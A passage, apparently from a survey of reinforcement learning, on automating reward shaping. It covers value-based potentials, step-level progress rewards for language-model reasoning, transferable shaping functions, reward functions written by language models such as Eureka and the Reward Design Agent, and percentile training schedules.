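If an agent has estimates of where the task reward is, it could also use them for shaping. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the value of a state is the chance of succeeding from there. Rewarding increases in value therefore rewards progress, whether the task is to open a door or to win a game.

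As in Mountain Car, rewarding the agent directly for a high score can go wrong. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) warns that an agent that directly maximises a learned value function may get stuck in places the function overrates. The paper therefore also uses the function as a potential.

The agent can learn these estimates during training. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online Learning of Shaping Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, had it learn a potential this way. One of their methods divides the task into both a coarse grid and a fine one. The coarse grid has fewer states, so the agent can learn rough values for it sooner and use them to guide learning on the fine grid.

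Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimates directly. The potential of a state is the agent's estimate for the best action there, multiplied by a scale η:

Φ(s) = η × max over a of Q(s, a)

The potential changes as the agent learns, so the original theorem, which assumes a fixed potential, doesn't cover this method. Many learning algorithms need only a one-line code change to use it.

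The team tested it on 40 Atari games, with five training runs for each setting. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. However, for each game the team tried six values of η and reported the results for the best one. Picking the best of six would produce some apparent improvements by chance, so the game-by-game results probably overstate the benefit.

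### When the early estimate is wrong

An agent that rewards itself for reaching states it thinks are good could reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it values a state at 1 when the true value is 0, and it enters that state from one it correctly values at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no shaping, the agent would revise its estimate for that step towards 0.9. With η = 1, it also receives a shaping reward of 0.9, so it revises the estimate towards 1.8 and the error grows instead of shrinking.

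Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the estimates converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Their Atari experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the upper limit about 0.005. But they set η between 0.5 and 10, at least about 100 times the limit, so the proof doesn't cover those experiments. Values above the limit can still work, since learning in a small grid world was fastest at about three times the limit.

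It is also unclear how much new information the method gives the agent. Adamczyk and colleagues showed that, for a simple algorithm that learns the values of states, the method has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. The equivalence isn't exact for the algorithm they used on Atari, but it suggests that part of the benefit could come from learning faster from the same information.

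The agent's estimates can't contain information the agent hasn't yet obtained. If they all start at zero and the agent has never found a reward, the potential and the shaping term are zero everywhere. In the nine-room maze, where agents with only the task reward never reached the goal, this method would have had no rewards to learn from.

### Progress in a chain of reasoning

Progress rewards are more promising when the learner can already succeed some of the time, as a large language model learning to solve mathematics problems often can. The usual task reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no direct information about which of its many steps helped.

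Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed rewarding each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. One way to estimate that chance is to complete the solution many times from the same point. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed from the start of a problem. If 50 of 100 succeed after the first step, that step earns 0.2. If the next step contains a mistake and only 10 of 100 then succeed, it earns −0.4.

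These rewards form a telescoping sum, as in potential-based shaping. If the chance after the last step is set to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards for a whole solution add up to 0.7 if the answer is correct and −0.3 if it is wrong. The model therefore can't increase the total by adding steps that look useful but lead nowhere, but each step now gets its own share of the credit.

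Setlur and colleagues argue for measuring progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. A very strong prover might solve the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one might never solve it, so in both cases the measured progress would be close to zero. But the prover can be weaker than the model in training, and they found that weaker provers could improve stronger models.

Running many attempts after every step takes a lot of computation, so another model was trained to predict the progress. Compared with rewards from a model that judged only final answers, these step rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and improved accuracy by more than 6%.

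Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to longer reasoning in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divided a model's output into blocks and added a bonus for each block that raised the chance of eventual success. This improved mathematical reasoning two to three times as much as rewarding the final answer alone, and the models used their tokens (the pieces of text they produce) about 1.5 times as efficiently.

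This is better evidence for the progress rule than the Atari results, because the estimates added information about individual steps that the final reward didn't provide. However, it comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and the model can restart from any point in a solution. A robot can't easily return to the same physical situation to retry it many times.

### Novelty before the first success, progress after it

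The main advantage of rewarding novelty is that it works before the agent knows where the reward is, but its main weakness is that the bonus doesn't depend on what the task requires. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the agent has to leave easier doors closed and save two keys for the last two doors. Opening an easier door earns points immediately, and the novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so Burda and colleagues' agents rarely found the right strategy.

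A progress reward could favour saving the keys only if the estimate already reflected how useful they would be later. An agent relying on its own experience would have to get through the last doors before it could learn this. A language model faces the same difficulty on a problem that neither it nor the prover ever solves, because every step would appear to make no progress.

The two rules therefore suit different stages of learning. An agent that doesn't know where the reward is would do better to start with novelty, which can help it find its first successes. Progress can then help it repeat them more reliably, and an agent that already succeeds in some of its attempts can use progress from the beginning.

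## Learning one shaping function from many tasks

An agent that has never succeeded at a task has no estimate of its progress to use as a reward, but it may have succeeded at similar tasks. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) proposed that an agent learn a shaping function from earlier tasks and use it in later ones. Nobody would have to write the function by hand, and the agent could practise on easy tasks before attempting a hard one.

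The values an agent learns in one task often make no sense in another. In *A Framework for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Konidaris gives the example of a robot that has to find heat sources in buildings. The robot maps each building and learns the value of each position. A position 12 metres east of the entrance might be next to the heat source in one building and in a broom cupboard in another, so the values learned in the first building are no use in the second. But the robot also has a temperature gauge, which works the same way everywhere. In the first building, the robot can learn that a higher reading predicts the reward, which will help it search the second.

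### Features that keep their meaning

Konidaris and colleagues developed this idea in their 2012 paper. They call the description an agent uses to solve one particular task its problem-space. For the robot, this is its position on the map of one building. The agent-space consists of features that exist in every task and always mean the same thing, such as the temperature reading. Each of these features is a function of both the task and the agent's current state:

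f = ξ(θ, s)

Here θ is whatever distinguishes one task from another, such as the building's layout, and s is the state. For example, the distance to the nearest wall depends on the layout and the robot's position, but the rule for calculating it is the same in every task.

Tasks are related if they share an agent-space. They are reward-linked if they also reward the same thing, such as finding a heat source. Values can carry over only between tasks that are at least roughly reward-linked. A robot that has learned to head for warmth will go the wrong way if its next task is to find the coldest room.

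If an agent could solve every task using the agent-space alone, it could learn a single policy for all of them and would have nothing to transfer. The robot can't do this because two places can have the same temperature but require it to move in different directions, so it learns each task on a map and uses the gauge for guidance.

The method has four steps:

1. The agent learns a task in the usual way, which gives it a value for each state it visits.
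2. It pairs each value with the agent-space features it observed in that state.
3. It fits a function, L, that predicts the value from those features.
4. In a new task, it uses L's predictions as its initial value estimates or as a potential, and then learns as usual.

Wiewiora's result implies that the two options in step 4 are equivalent. Konidaris and colleagues call L a portable shaping function, and each new task provides more pairs for improving it.

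### Learning which beacon to follow

The team tested the method on a task in which the agent had to move a rod around obstacles until its tip touched a target. The agent could slide the rod one unit forwards or backwards, or turn it by 10 degrees. It lost 1 point for each action and gained 1,000 for reaching the target. The problem-space was the rod's position and angle. For the agent-space, the team added five beacons to each room, with signals that grew weaker with distance and that the agent could sense separately.

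In one experiment, the first beacon was always at the target and the other four were in random places. The agent had to discover this for itself. It practised in small rooms of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units, and the team then tested it in a 40 by 40 room, where the shortest solution took 69 steps. Agents with no practice needed over 100,000 steps on average to reach the target for the first time. After one practice room, the average was just over 70,000 or lower, and after six it was between 20,000 and 40,000.

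In another experiment, three beacons formed a triangle around the target. The relationship between their signals and the value was harder to learn, but the signals were more informative. After practising in a single room, agents needed at most just over 25,000 steps. In both experiments, a simple version of L, with one weight per beacon and a constant, did about as well as a more complex one, so good features seem to have mattered more than a sophisticated function.

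L helped mainly in the first few episodes. Agents that used it took at least as many episodes to settle on a good route as agents that started every state at a value of 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that L's predictions were too optimistic, so the agents had to unlearn some of them.

### From five players to nine

The beacons were artificial, and the team had put one of them on the target. Keepaway, a simulated game of robot football, is a more realistic test. Keepers try to keep the ball while takers try to win it. The keeper with the ball learns when to hold it and when to pass, and the other players follow fixed rules. The state consists of distances and angles between players and distances to the centre of the field. It has 13 numbers for three keepers and two takers, and 25 for five keepers and four takers.

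Konidaris and colleagues used the 25 numbers from the largest game as the agent-space. In smaller games they filled in values for the missing players, for example by placing missing takers as far away as possible. Agents practised with three keepers and two takers, then moved to the largest game. The team measured how long the agents took to reach a benchmark average of 8.5 seconds keeping the ball.

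| Practice episodes in the small game | Hours of practice | Hours to reach the benchmark in the large game | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 14.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 |

All of this practice saved time in the large game, which Konidaris and colleagues call weak transfer. Strong transfer means saving time overall, including practice, and it occurred only with moderate amounts of practice. When agents moved to a game with four keepers and three takers instead, 5,000 practice episodes cut the learning time from 5.6 hours to 1.4, but no amount of practice reduced the total time. Weak transfer is still useful if the agent needs to learn the small game anyway, or if it can reuse L in many later games.

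### Which features to shape with

In both experiments, the researchers chose the agent-space in advance. More generally, researchers had been choosing one set of features for the value function and another for the shaping function, without saying precisely how the two differed. Snel and Whiteson's *Multi-Task Evolutionary Shaping Without Pre-Specified Representations* showed two ways to find a shaping function without choosing a separate set of features for it beforehand. Both used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far.

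The later paper *Learning Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes features that help represent the solution to one task from features that capture what stays the same across many tasks. The robot's position on a map is very informative about where the heat is in one building, but gives it almost no information about buildings in general. A temperature reading is less precise, but it's informative in every building. Shaping functions that an agent will reuse should depend on the second kind of feature.

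In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Snel and Whiteson (2011) compared several ways of deriving a shaping function from earlier tasks. They found that the most intuitive choice was not always the best and selecting the right features improved generalisation.

### Learning a starting point instead of an average

Zou and colleagues object that the earlier methods fit one function to the values from all the tasks, so the function averages those values where they differ. In the corridor with five positions, when the goal is at position 4, positions 1, 2 and 3 have optimal values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. When the goal is at position 0, the values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The averages are 0.905, 0.9 and 0.905, so at position 2 the averaged potential gives the agent no reason to prefer either direction, although one direction is better in each task.

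In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a potential that an agent could quickly adapt to whichever task it faced. Meta-learning means using many tasks to learn how to learn a new one. The team built on MAML, an existing method that finds initial settings for a neural network that let it learn new tasks in a few updates.

Their network has two outputs. One is V(s), an estimate of the state's optimal value, which serves as the potential. The other, A(s, a), is used to compare the actions available in that state. Together they give the agent's Q-values. In the 2021 version of the method, training works as follows:

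1. The program draws a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. In each task, the agent acts on the network's current estimates, with some random exploration, and records what happens.
3. The program makes a copy of the network for each task and improves it with one Q-learning update on that task's data.
4. It adjusts the original network so that copies of it would have smaller errors after such an update.
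5. It repeats the process with a new batch.

In step 4, the 2019 version instead moves the original network's estimates towards those of the improved copies. In the 2021 version, the starting network is judged by performance after learning, as Singh and colleagues' optimal reward is, so it doesn't have to be right for every task.

When the agent meets a new task, it begins with the trained network and alternates between two updates. It improves A by Q-learning on the shaped reward, with V as the potential, and it then moves V(s) towards

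V(s) + max over a of A(s, a)

With an ideal potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero. If the best action seems to be worth 0.1, the potential is 0.1 too low, and this update raises it. The shaping therefore gets more accurate as the agent learns the task.

If the new task has different actions, the agent can't use A. It can still keep V fixed as a potential, because V scores states and not actions. It learns everything else from scratch.

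### Tests on new poles, mazes and game levels

In the 2019 paper, Zou and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole with poles of different lengths, which changes how the cart and pole move. They trained the agent on poles between 0.25 and 5 units long, then tested it on 40 new poles from the same range. It typically reached the maximum score of 200 after 4 updates, compared with 8 for an agent that started with the same network but used ordinary MAML without shaping. The potential also sped up learning for new agents that could push the cart with any force, even though the training agents could only push left or right with a fixed force.

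Both papers also tested the method on mazes. The 2021 paper used 8 by 8 mazes, 1,000 for training and 40 new ones for testing. New agents learned faster with the learned potential than with hand-designed potentials based on straight-line distance or on the number of rows and columns to the goal. This is encouraging, but neither of those distances takes walls into account. A potential based on shortest-path length would have been a harder comparison, since it worked much better than straight-line distance in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments.

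When Zou and colleagues replaced the learned potential with a randomly initialised network, the median agent scored zero after the same number of updates, so the benefit came from what the network had learned. The method also beat the averaging approach on *CoinRun*, a video game whose levels a program generates, when the team trained it on 2,000 levels and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

These test tasks were all new but came from the same distribution as the training tasks. No pole was longer than the longest in the training range, and no maze was larger. The results therefore support reusing a shaping function within a family of tasks but give little evidence about tasks outside it. The comparisons with unshaped agents also do not count the meta-training, so they demonstrate weak transfer, not strong transfer.

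Zou and colleagues doubt that their method would generalise to tasks that differ in kind, such as a set of robot-hand tasks that includes pushing, sliding and pressing.

### One reward model for many robot tasks

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to that example in *Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation tasks. Its ML10 version has ten training tasks and five different test tasks, while ML50 has 45 training tasks and five test tasks. They made the rewards sparse, giving 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

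Their system, CenRA, has a separate policy agent for each task and one central reward agent that provides extra rewards to all of them. The reward agent is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It observes a policy agent's state and action, and its own "action" is to choose a number within a fixed range, which becomes the extra reward. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each policy agent takes an action in its own task, and the system stores what happened.
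2. The policy agent learns from the task reward plus λ times the extra reward, with λ set to 0.5.
3. The system draws a sample of stored experience from all the tasks.
4. The reward agent updates its estimate of future task reward and becomes more likely to choose extra rewards that went with better results than it expected.

In step 3, the system draws more experience from tasks where the policy agent is doing badly and from tasks that are unlike the others. This weighting stops easy tasks from dominating. It raised the range of average scores on four training mazes from 0.63–0.83 to 0.89–0.93.

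For each new task, Ma and colleagues trained a new policy agent but kept the old reward agent, either frozen or still learning. They compared this with training without extra reward and with ReLara, an earlier system that trains a new reward agent for each task.

| Test tasks | No extra reward | New reward agent (ReLara) | Old reward agent, frozen | Old reward agent, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
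| ML10, five tasks | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ML50, five tasks | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2D maze, one task | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Picking up an object in a 3D maze, one task | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The Meta-World results are the best evidence here that a learned shaping function can help with tasks that differ in more than their layout. Even the frozen reward agent came close to the best score. It did less well in the 3D maze, where letting it keep learning raised the score from 0.68 to 0.96. This suggests that the shaping function has to change for some new tasks.

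The averages over five test tasks could hide a failure on one of them, and the two maze domains had only one test task each. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether reusing the trained policy agents would have worked as well on the new tasks as reusing the reward agent. CenRA adds its rewards directly and not as differences in a potential, so the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same. It also requires states and actions to have the same format in every task, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For example, a reward agent trained on a robot arm couldn't process the observations of a car with different sensors.

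### Where transfer fails

A learned shaping function can't help in a new task that shares no features with the earlier ones. Features that seem to be shared but mean something different in the new task can be worse than no shared features.

Konidaris and colleagues tested this in the rod task with a single beacon, which they placed at

b = (1 − η)g + ηr

where g is the target's position, r is a random position and η is the amount of noise. During practice η was 0, so the beacon was always on the target. The team then raised η in the test room. The learned function still helped when η was below 0.5. When η was 1 and the beacon's position was completely random, agents could take nearly four times as long to reach the target for the first time. More practice made this worse, presumably because the agents had learned to rely on the beacon more heavily.

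The agents did better when the beacon was as noisy in practice as in the test. The shaping function then helped until η rose above 0.6. This suggests that practice tasks should be as noisy as the tasks the agent will face later.

Even perfectly reliable features will mislead an agent if the tasks aren't reward-linked. Konidaris and colleagues point out that an agent with experience only of earlier tasks can't know whether a new one is reward-linked until it has completed at least one episode. They think this is less of a problem in practice, because the agent will usually have some information about the task in advance. It could keep a library of shaping functions and use a description of the new task to choose one.

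If the agent uses the learned function as a potential, a bad function can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. In the rod task, agents recovered after their first episode unless the beacon's position was completely random. CenRA doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so a reward agent that has learned to reward the wrong behaviour could do lasting harm if it stays frozen.

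### How much hand work remains

These methods replace the hand-designed shaping function, but someone still has to choose the shared features. Konidaris expects this to be about as hard as designing the state description for an ordinary task, and notes that researchers have had much less practice at it. In Keepaway, the team had to decide how to represent absent players. In Zou and colleagues' mazes, every map showed the agent, the goal and the walls in the same format, so the network could learn something like "nearness to the goal" that applied to new maps. If the state hadn't included the goal's position, the starting potential would have had the same problem as the averaged one in the corridor.

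So some hand-design is still needed, but less of it. The designer has to know which features mean the same thing in different tasks, but not how much each is worth. In the rod task, nobody told the agent which beacon to follow. The features only have to be correlated with value. They don't have to be good enough for choosing actions, as they would if the agent were transferring a skill such as opening a door. Robots get many suitable features from their sensors without any extra design.

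A common agent-space also saves work when there are many tasks. Connecting ten tasks to one agent-space takes ten mappings, whereas writing a separate translation between each pair takes 45. Pairwise translations may work slightly better, however. Konidaris and colleagues say that earlier Keepaway results with hand-made translations seem a little better than their own, although the benchmarks were too different to compare directly.

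Programs can do part of the matching. Konidaris and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone that tries every way of pairing the variables in one task with those in another. It learns a model of how the variables change in the first task, then picks the pairing with which that model best predicts the changes in the second. The method needs little data, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

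A more recent approach builds the shared features from predictions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each state by the task-independent outcomes the agent can expect from there. The paper is about transferring skills, but shaping functions could use the same kind of description. This would still require outcomes that mean the same thing in every task.

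## Language models that write reward functions

A shaping function learned from earlier tasks is useful only if the new task shares features with them. A large language model can avoid this limitation by reading a description of the new task and writing a reward function for it as a short computer program. Each task still gets its own reward function, but the same procedure produces all of them.

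### From a task description to a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the system that most later work starts from. Eureka takes a sentence describing the task and the code of the simulated environment, without any reward code it may contain. The code tells the language model which variables it can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. The system then repeats a loop:

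1. The language model, in this case GPT-4, writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one that runs without errors.
3. It scores each agent with the task's own measure of success, called the fitness function.
4. It picks the reward whose agent scored highest and summarises how training went, including the size of each term in the reward at several points.
5. The language model reads this reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

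For example, one task was to turn an object in a robot hand to a target orientation. After some revisions, the reward was

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin

The rotation term rewards the hand for getting the object closer to the target orientation, the distance term rewards it for keeping a fingertip near the object, and the last term penalises fast spinning. The language model arrived at this version by making the rotation term more sensitive, changing the distance formula and adding the spin penalty. People make the same kinds of change when they design rewards by trial and error.

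The summary of individual terms helps the model identify which part of a reward isn't working. When Ma and colleagues gave it only the fitness score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 rewards also did better than a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

Eureka looks for the reward function that gives the trained agent the highest fitness. This is Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem applied to a single task instead of a distribution of tasks.

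### Comparisons with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot and compared its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all 9 from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from the other). The result is still strong, especially as the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

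On the tasks where the team also tried starting Eureka from a human-written reward, the resulting reward was better than both the human one and the one Eureka usually produced. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. That fits Booth and colleagues' experiment, where participants knew that hunger and thirst mattered but often got the balance between them wrong.

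*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a similar approach, but with a compact description of the environment written by experts instead of its full code. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better. The system also taught two simulated robots six new movements, such as a back flip, which the researchers judged from videos to succeed 94% to 100% of the time. Agents trained in simulation could pick up and stack cubes with a real robot arm.

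Text2Reward gets its feedback from a person, who watches a video of the trained agent and comments in ordinary language. For example, a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up on its back, and a user could correct this by explaining which way up its body should be. In a cube-stacking task, this feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% in under three rounds, though it helped less when the first reward function was poor.

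Xie and colleagues also showed the language model an expert's reward for a similar task. This helped considerably on two of the harder tasks, which suggests that some shaping strategies transfer between tasks even when the reward functions do not.

### What the Reward Design Agent adds

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Eureka on a task where a humanoid robot has to walk up to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka produced a robot that threw the box. This counted as success because the benchmark checks only whether the box reaches the target. Eureka's numerical summaries didn't show whether the robot had thrown the box or pushed it.

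The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text. It adds three steps to the loop:

1. Before writing any rewards, the model divides the instruction into subtasks, each with its own term in the reward.
2. After training, it looks at images from three of each agent's attempts and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason.
3. The system keeps the reward with the highest average subtask score. The model can then reword one subtask, and it revises the reward to fix the main failures.

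In one round of the box task, the robot leaned on the box with its chest. The model gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face" a score of 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so a robot pushing with its chest would earn very little for moving the box.

Lee and colleagues measured the success rate with each benchmark's own yes-or-no check. To measure alignment with the instruction, they used GPT-4.1 to rate five videos of each trained agent, four times per video, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three agents per task, this gave 60 ratings per task, which they averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also ran Eureka with GPT-5 and the same amount of computation.

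| | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in alignment came from looking at what the robot did. On two tasks, pushing the box and plugging in a charger, this step raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then raised it to 0.84.

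### Why RDA sometimes succeeds less often

RDA had a lower success rate than Eureka on 5 of the 16 tasks. One likely reason is that it chooses rewards by their subtask scores rather than by success. A robot that follows most of the instruction but stops just short of the target can therefore score higher than one that gets a box to the target by throwing it.

Rewards for different subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the robot had to catch a ball and throw it into a basket, but the reward for catching discouraged it from trying to throw. RDA never succeeded at this task, while Eureka succeeded a third of the time. Some of the other differences between the two methods may be due to chance, because each task had only three training runs. For example, RDA's success rate of 0.67 at stacking cubes, compared with 1.00 for Eureka, could reflect a single failed run.

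The basketball task also raises doubts about the alignment ratings. RDA got a perfect alignment score of 1.00, even though the robot never scored a basket. GPT-4.1's instructions reserved the top rating for videos in which the robot achieved every goal, so it probably failed to detect that the ball hadn't gone in. Without this task, RDA's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls to 0.60 and Eureka's to 0.46. RDA still scores higher, but by a smaller margin, and the ratings come from a model that made at least one serious mistake.

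### New gaits for other robots

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) also used video feedback, but for tasks where the goal is a particular style of movement, such as making a four-legged robot trot or canter. Their system keeps a tree of every reward it has tried, along with how the robot trained on each one behaved. If a revision makes things worse, the language model can go back to an earlier reward and revise it differently.

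Across seven tasks on four simulated robots, ROOT got an average alignment rating of 4.14 out of 5 from a video model, compared with 3.56 for the best of five other systems. People preferred ROOT's results in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a fairly modest advantage. The team also ran a trot learned in simulation on a physical robot.

Eureka did very badly on some of these tasks. Its accuracy was about 1% for cantering and 2% for crawling sideways like a crab, compared with 71% and 48% for ROOT. Text2Reward did better than both at the crab crawl, with 65%. Eureka's low scores may have more to do with the set-up than with how unusual the movements were, because it also did poorly at making two standard test robots run forward, yet did about as well as most of the other systems at trotting.

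### Replacing the task reward or adding to it

Bahrpeyma classifies both Text2Reward and Eureka as reward replacement, although Text2Reward's subtitle describes it as reward shaping. In both, the agent trains on the generated reward alone. Eureka uses the fitness function to choose between generated rewards, but doesn't add it to the agent's reward.

The guarantee of potential-based shaping therefore doesn't cover these systems. Any generated reward can be written as the task reward plus a difference, but neither system requires that difference to be potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus on every step can give an agent a reason to delay finishing the task, as the novelty bonus did in DoorKey.

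A generated reward function might give a robot some reward for every step on which it holds a cube above a target. RDA prompts the language model to include a large one-off reward for success, but the robot could still collect more reward in total by never putting the cube down.

Eureka would probably catch this mistake, because an agent that never puts the cube down would have a low fitness score. But this protection comes from testing rather than proof, and it covers only failures that the fitness function measures, which did not include throwing the box.

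A language model can also supply a term that the system adds to the task reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to help learn a potential function. This could restore policy invariance, but the system keeps revising the potential during training, and Bahrpeyma could not confirm that the invariance still holds. That depends on how the system recalculates stored rewards from earlier steps, which is unclear from the published description.

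### Is this the end of hand-crafting?

The best argument that reward shaping can be generalised is that one procedure works for many tasks. Eureka used no task-specific prompts or reward templates for its 29 tasks, and its rewards often outperformed those that experts had designed for each task. This largely undermines the premise that a person has to write down the knowledge in a shaping function. Each reward still needs testing, which a program can also do.

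However, Eureka still needs people to define success by writing a fitness function, which is easy for opening a drawer but harder for moving naturally. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that aims to remove this requirement by having the language model also write the measures of performance. Three automatically written evaluators then vote on which reward is best.

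Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using a small, cheap language model. On average, both systems did worse than the default human-written reward on every task. LEARN-Opt's best run out of ten beat the default on three tasks. But Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run with performance measures they had written themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that LEARN-Opt could have picked it out unaided.

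The second problem is the amount of computing required. Eureka's searches covered up to 400 rewards per task (five searches, each with five rounds of 16), and each working reward required a full training run. RDA needed 20 to 40 GPU-hours for each tabletop task and 240 to 360 for each humanoid task. Trying fewer rewards saves time, but in tests on two tasks, cutting the number per round from eight to one reduced RDA's success rate from 1.00 to 0.20.

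Some of this computation is wasted. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found cases where Eureka had written the same reward several times in slightly different code. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies tree search to make better use of earlier results, while *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns different language models to try new ideas, make cautious improvements and combine the best rewards so far. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examines whether training on many tasks in advance could remove the need for repeated rounds. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning and has the language model revise its code after each attempt by the robot. This takes much less computation, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

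The third problem is that the benchmark may have been in the language model's training data. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for Eureka, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Most of Eureka's rewards were also quite different from the human-written ones, and a few were negatively correlated with them, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have copied them.

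The same argument doesn't work for RDA. Its two benchmarks date from 2024, and it used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, whose training data could have included the human-written rewards. Copying those rewards wouldn't explain why RDA did so much better than them, but exposure to the tasks and other people's solutions might have helped. A fairer test of the procedure's generality would use robots and tasks first made public after the language model's training data ended.

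## The case for shaping that changes as the agent learns

Eureka and the Reward Design Agent revise a reward function between training runs. A designer or a program can also revise the shaping while an agent is still learning.

There are two reasons to change the shaping as the agent learns. First, an agent needs different help as it improves. A bonus for staying near the centre of the track helps a simulated racing car that can barely steer, but later keeps it from finding the best racing line. Second, training produces information nobody had at the start, such as which states tend to lead to success, and a fixed shaping function can't use it.

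The first reason is weaker for potential-based shaping. A fixed potential acts like a first guess that the agent gradually corrects, and it doesn't change which policy is best, so it is usually redundant rather than harmful once the agent is skilled. The second reason still applies, because a fixed potential can't include anything learned after training starts.

### A standard that moves with the learner

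Skinner's trainer raised the standard as the dog improved, but had to judge when to ask for more. Percentile schedules replace that judgement with a formula. Platt's 1973 chapter *Percentile Reinforcement* presented them as a way to study shaping experimentally. The trainer ranks the learner's last m responses from lowest to highest and rewards the next response if it beats the one at rank k, where

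k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and w is the share of responses the trainer wants to reward. For example, if the trainer looks at the last nine responses and wants to reward 40% of them, k is 10 × 0.6 = 6.

Suppose a dog is learning to raise its head, and its last nine attempts, from lowest to highest, reached 40, 42, 43, 45, 46, 48, 50, 51 and 55 centimetres. The trainer clicks if the next attempt goes above the sixth height, 48. The dog reaches 52 and gets a click. The new attempt then replaces the oldest one in the record. If the oldest was 42, the sixth height is now 50, and the dog has to beat that next time.

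The formula works because a new response can rank in any of ten places relative to the last nine. It can be below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the eight gaps between them. If the dog's performance is steady and there are no ties, each place is equally likely, and four of the ten are above the sixth-lowest response. An improving dog will earn rewards for more than 40% of its responses until the last nine reflect its improvement, and a dog that is getting tired will earn fewer until the standard falls.

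With a fixed line on the wall at 58 centimetres, this dog would get no clicks at first, and once it could reach 70 every time, it would get a click for every attempt. In either case, it couldn't learn from the clicks which of its attempts were better. Raising the line by hand makes the reward both more selective and less frequent, whereas a percentile schedule keeps the frequency roughly constant.

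Galbicka (1994), in *Shaping in the 21st Century*, argued for using these schedules outside the laboratory, where researchers had used them for two decades. He wrote that they would make training more consistent between trainers and between learners, while keeping the sensitivity to the individual that is "the hallmark of shaping".

The formula applies to any behaviour a trainer can rank. A standard it produces, such as 48 centimetres, suits only one dog at one moment, but the procedure is general because it calculates that number from the learner's own record. However, someone still has to choose what to measure. In Mountain Car, a percentile schedule based on distance to the flag would steadily raise the standard on the wrong measure.

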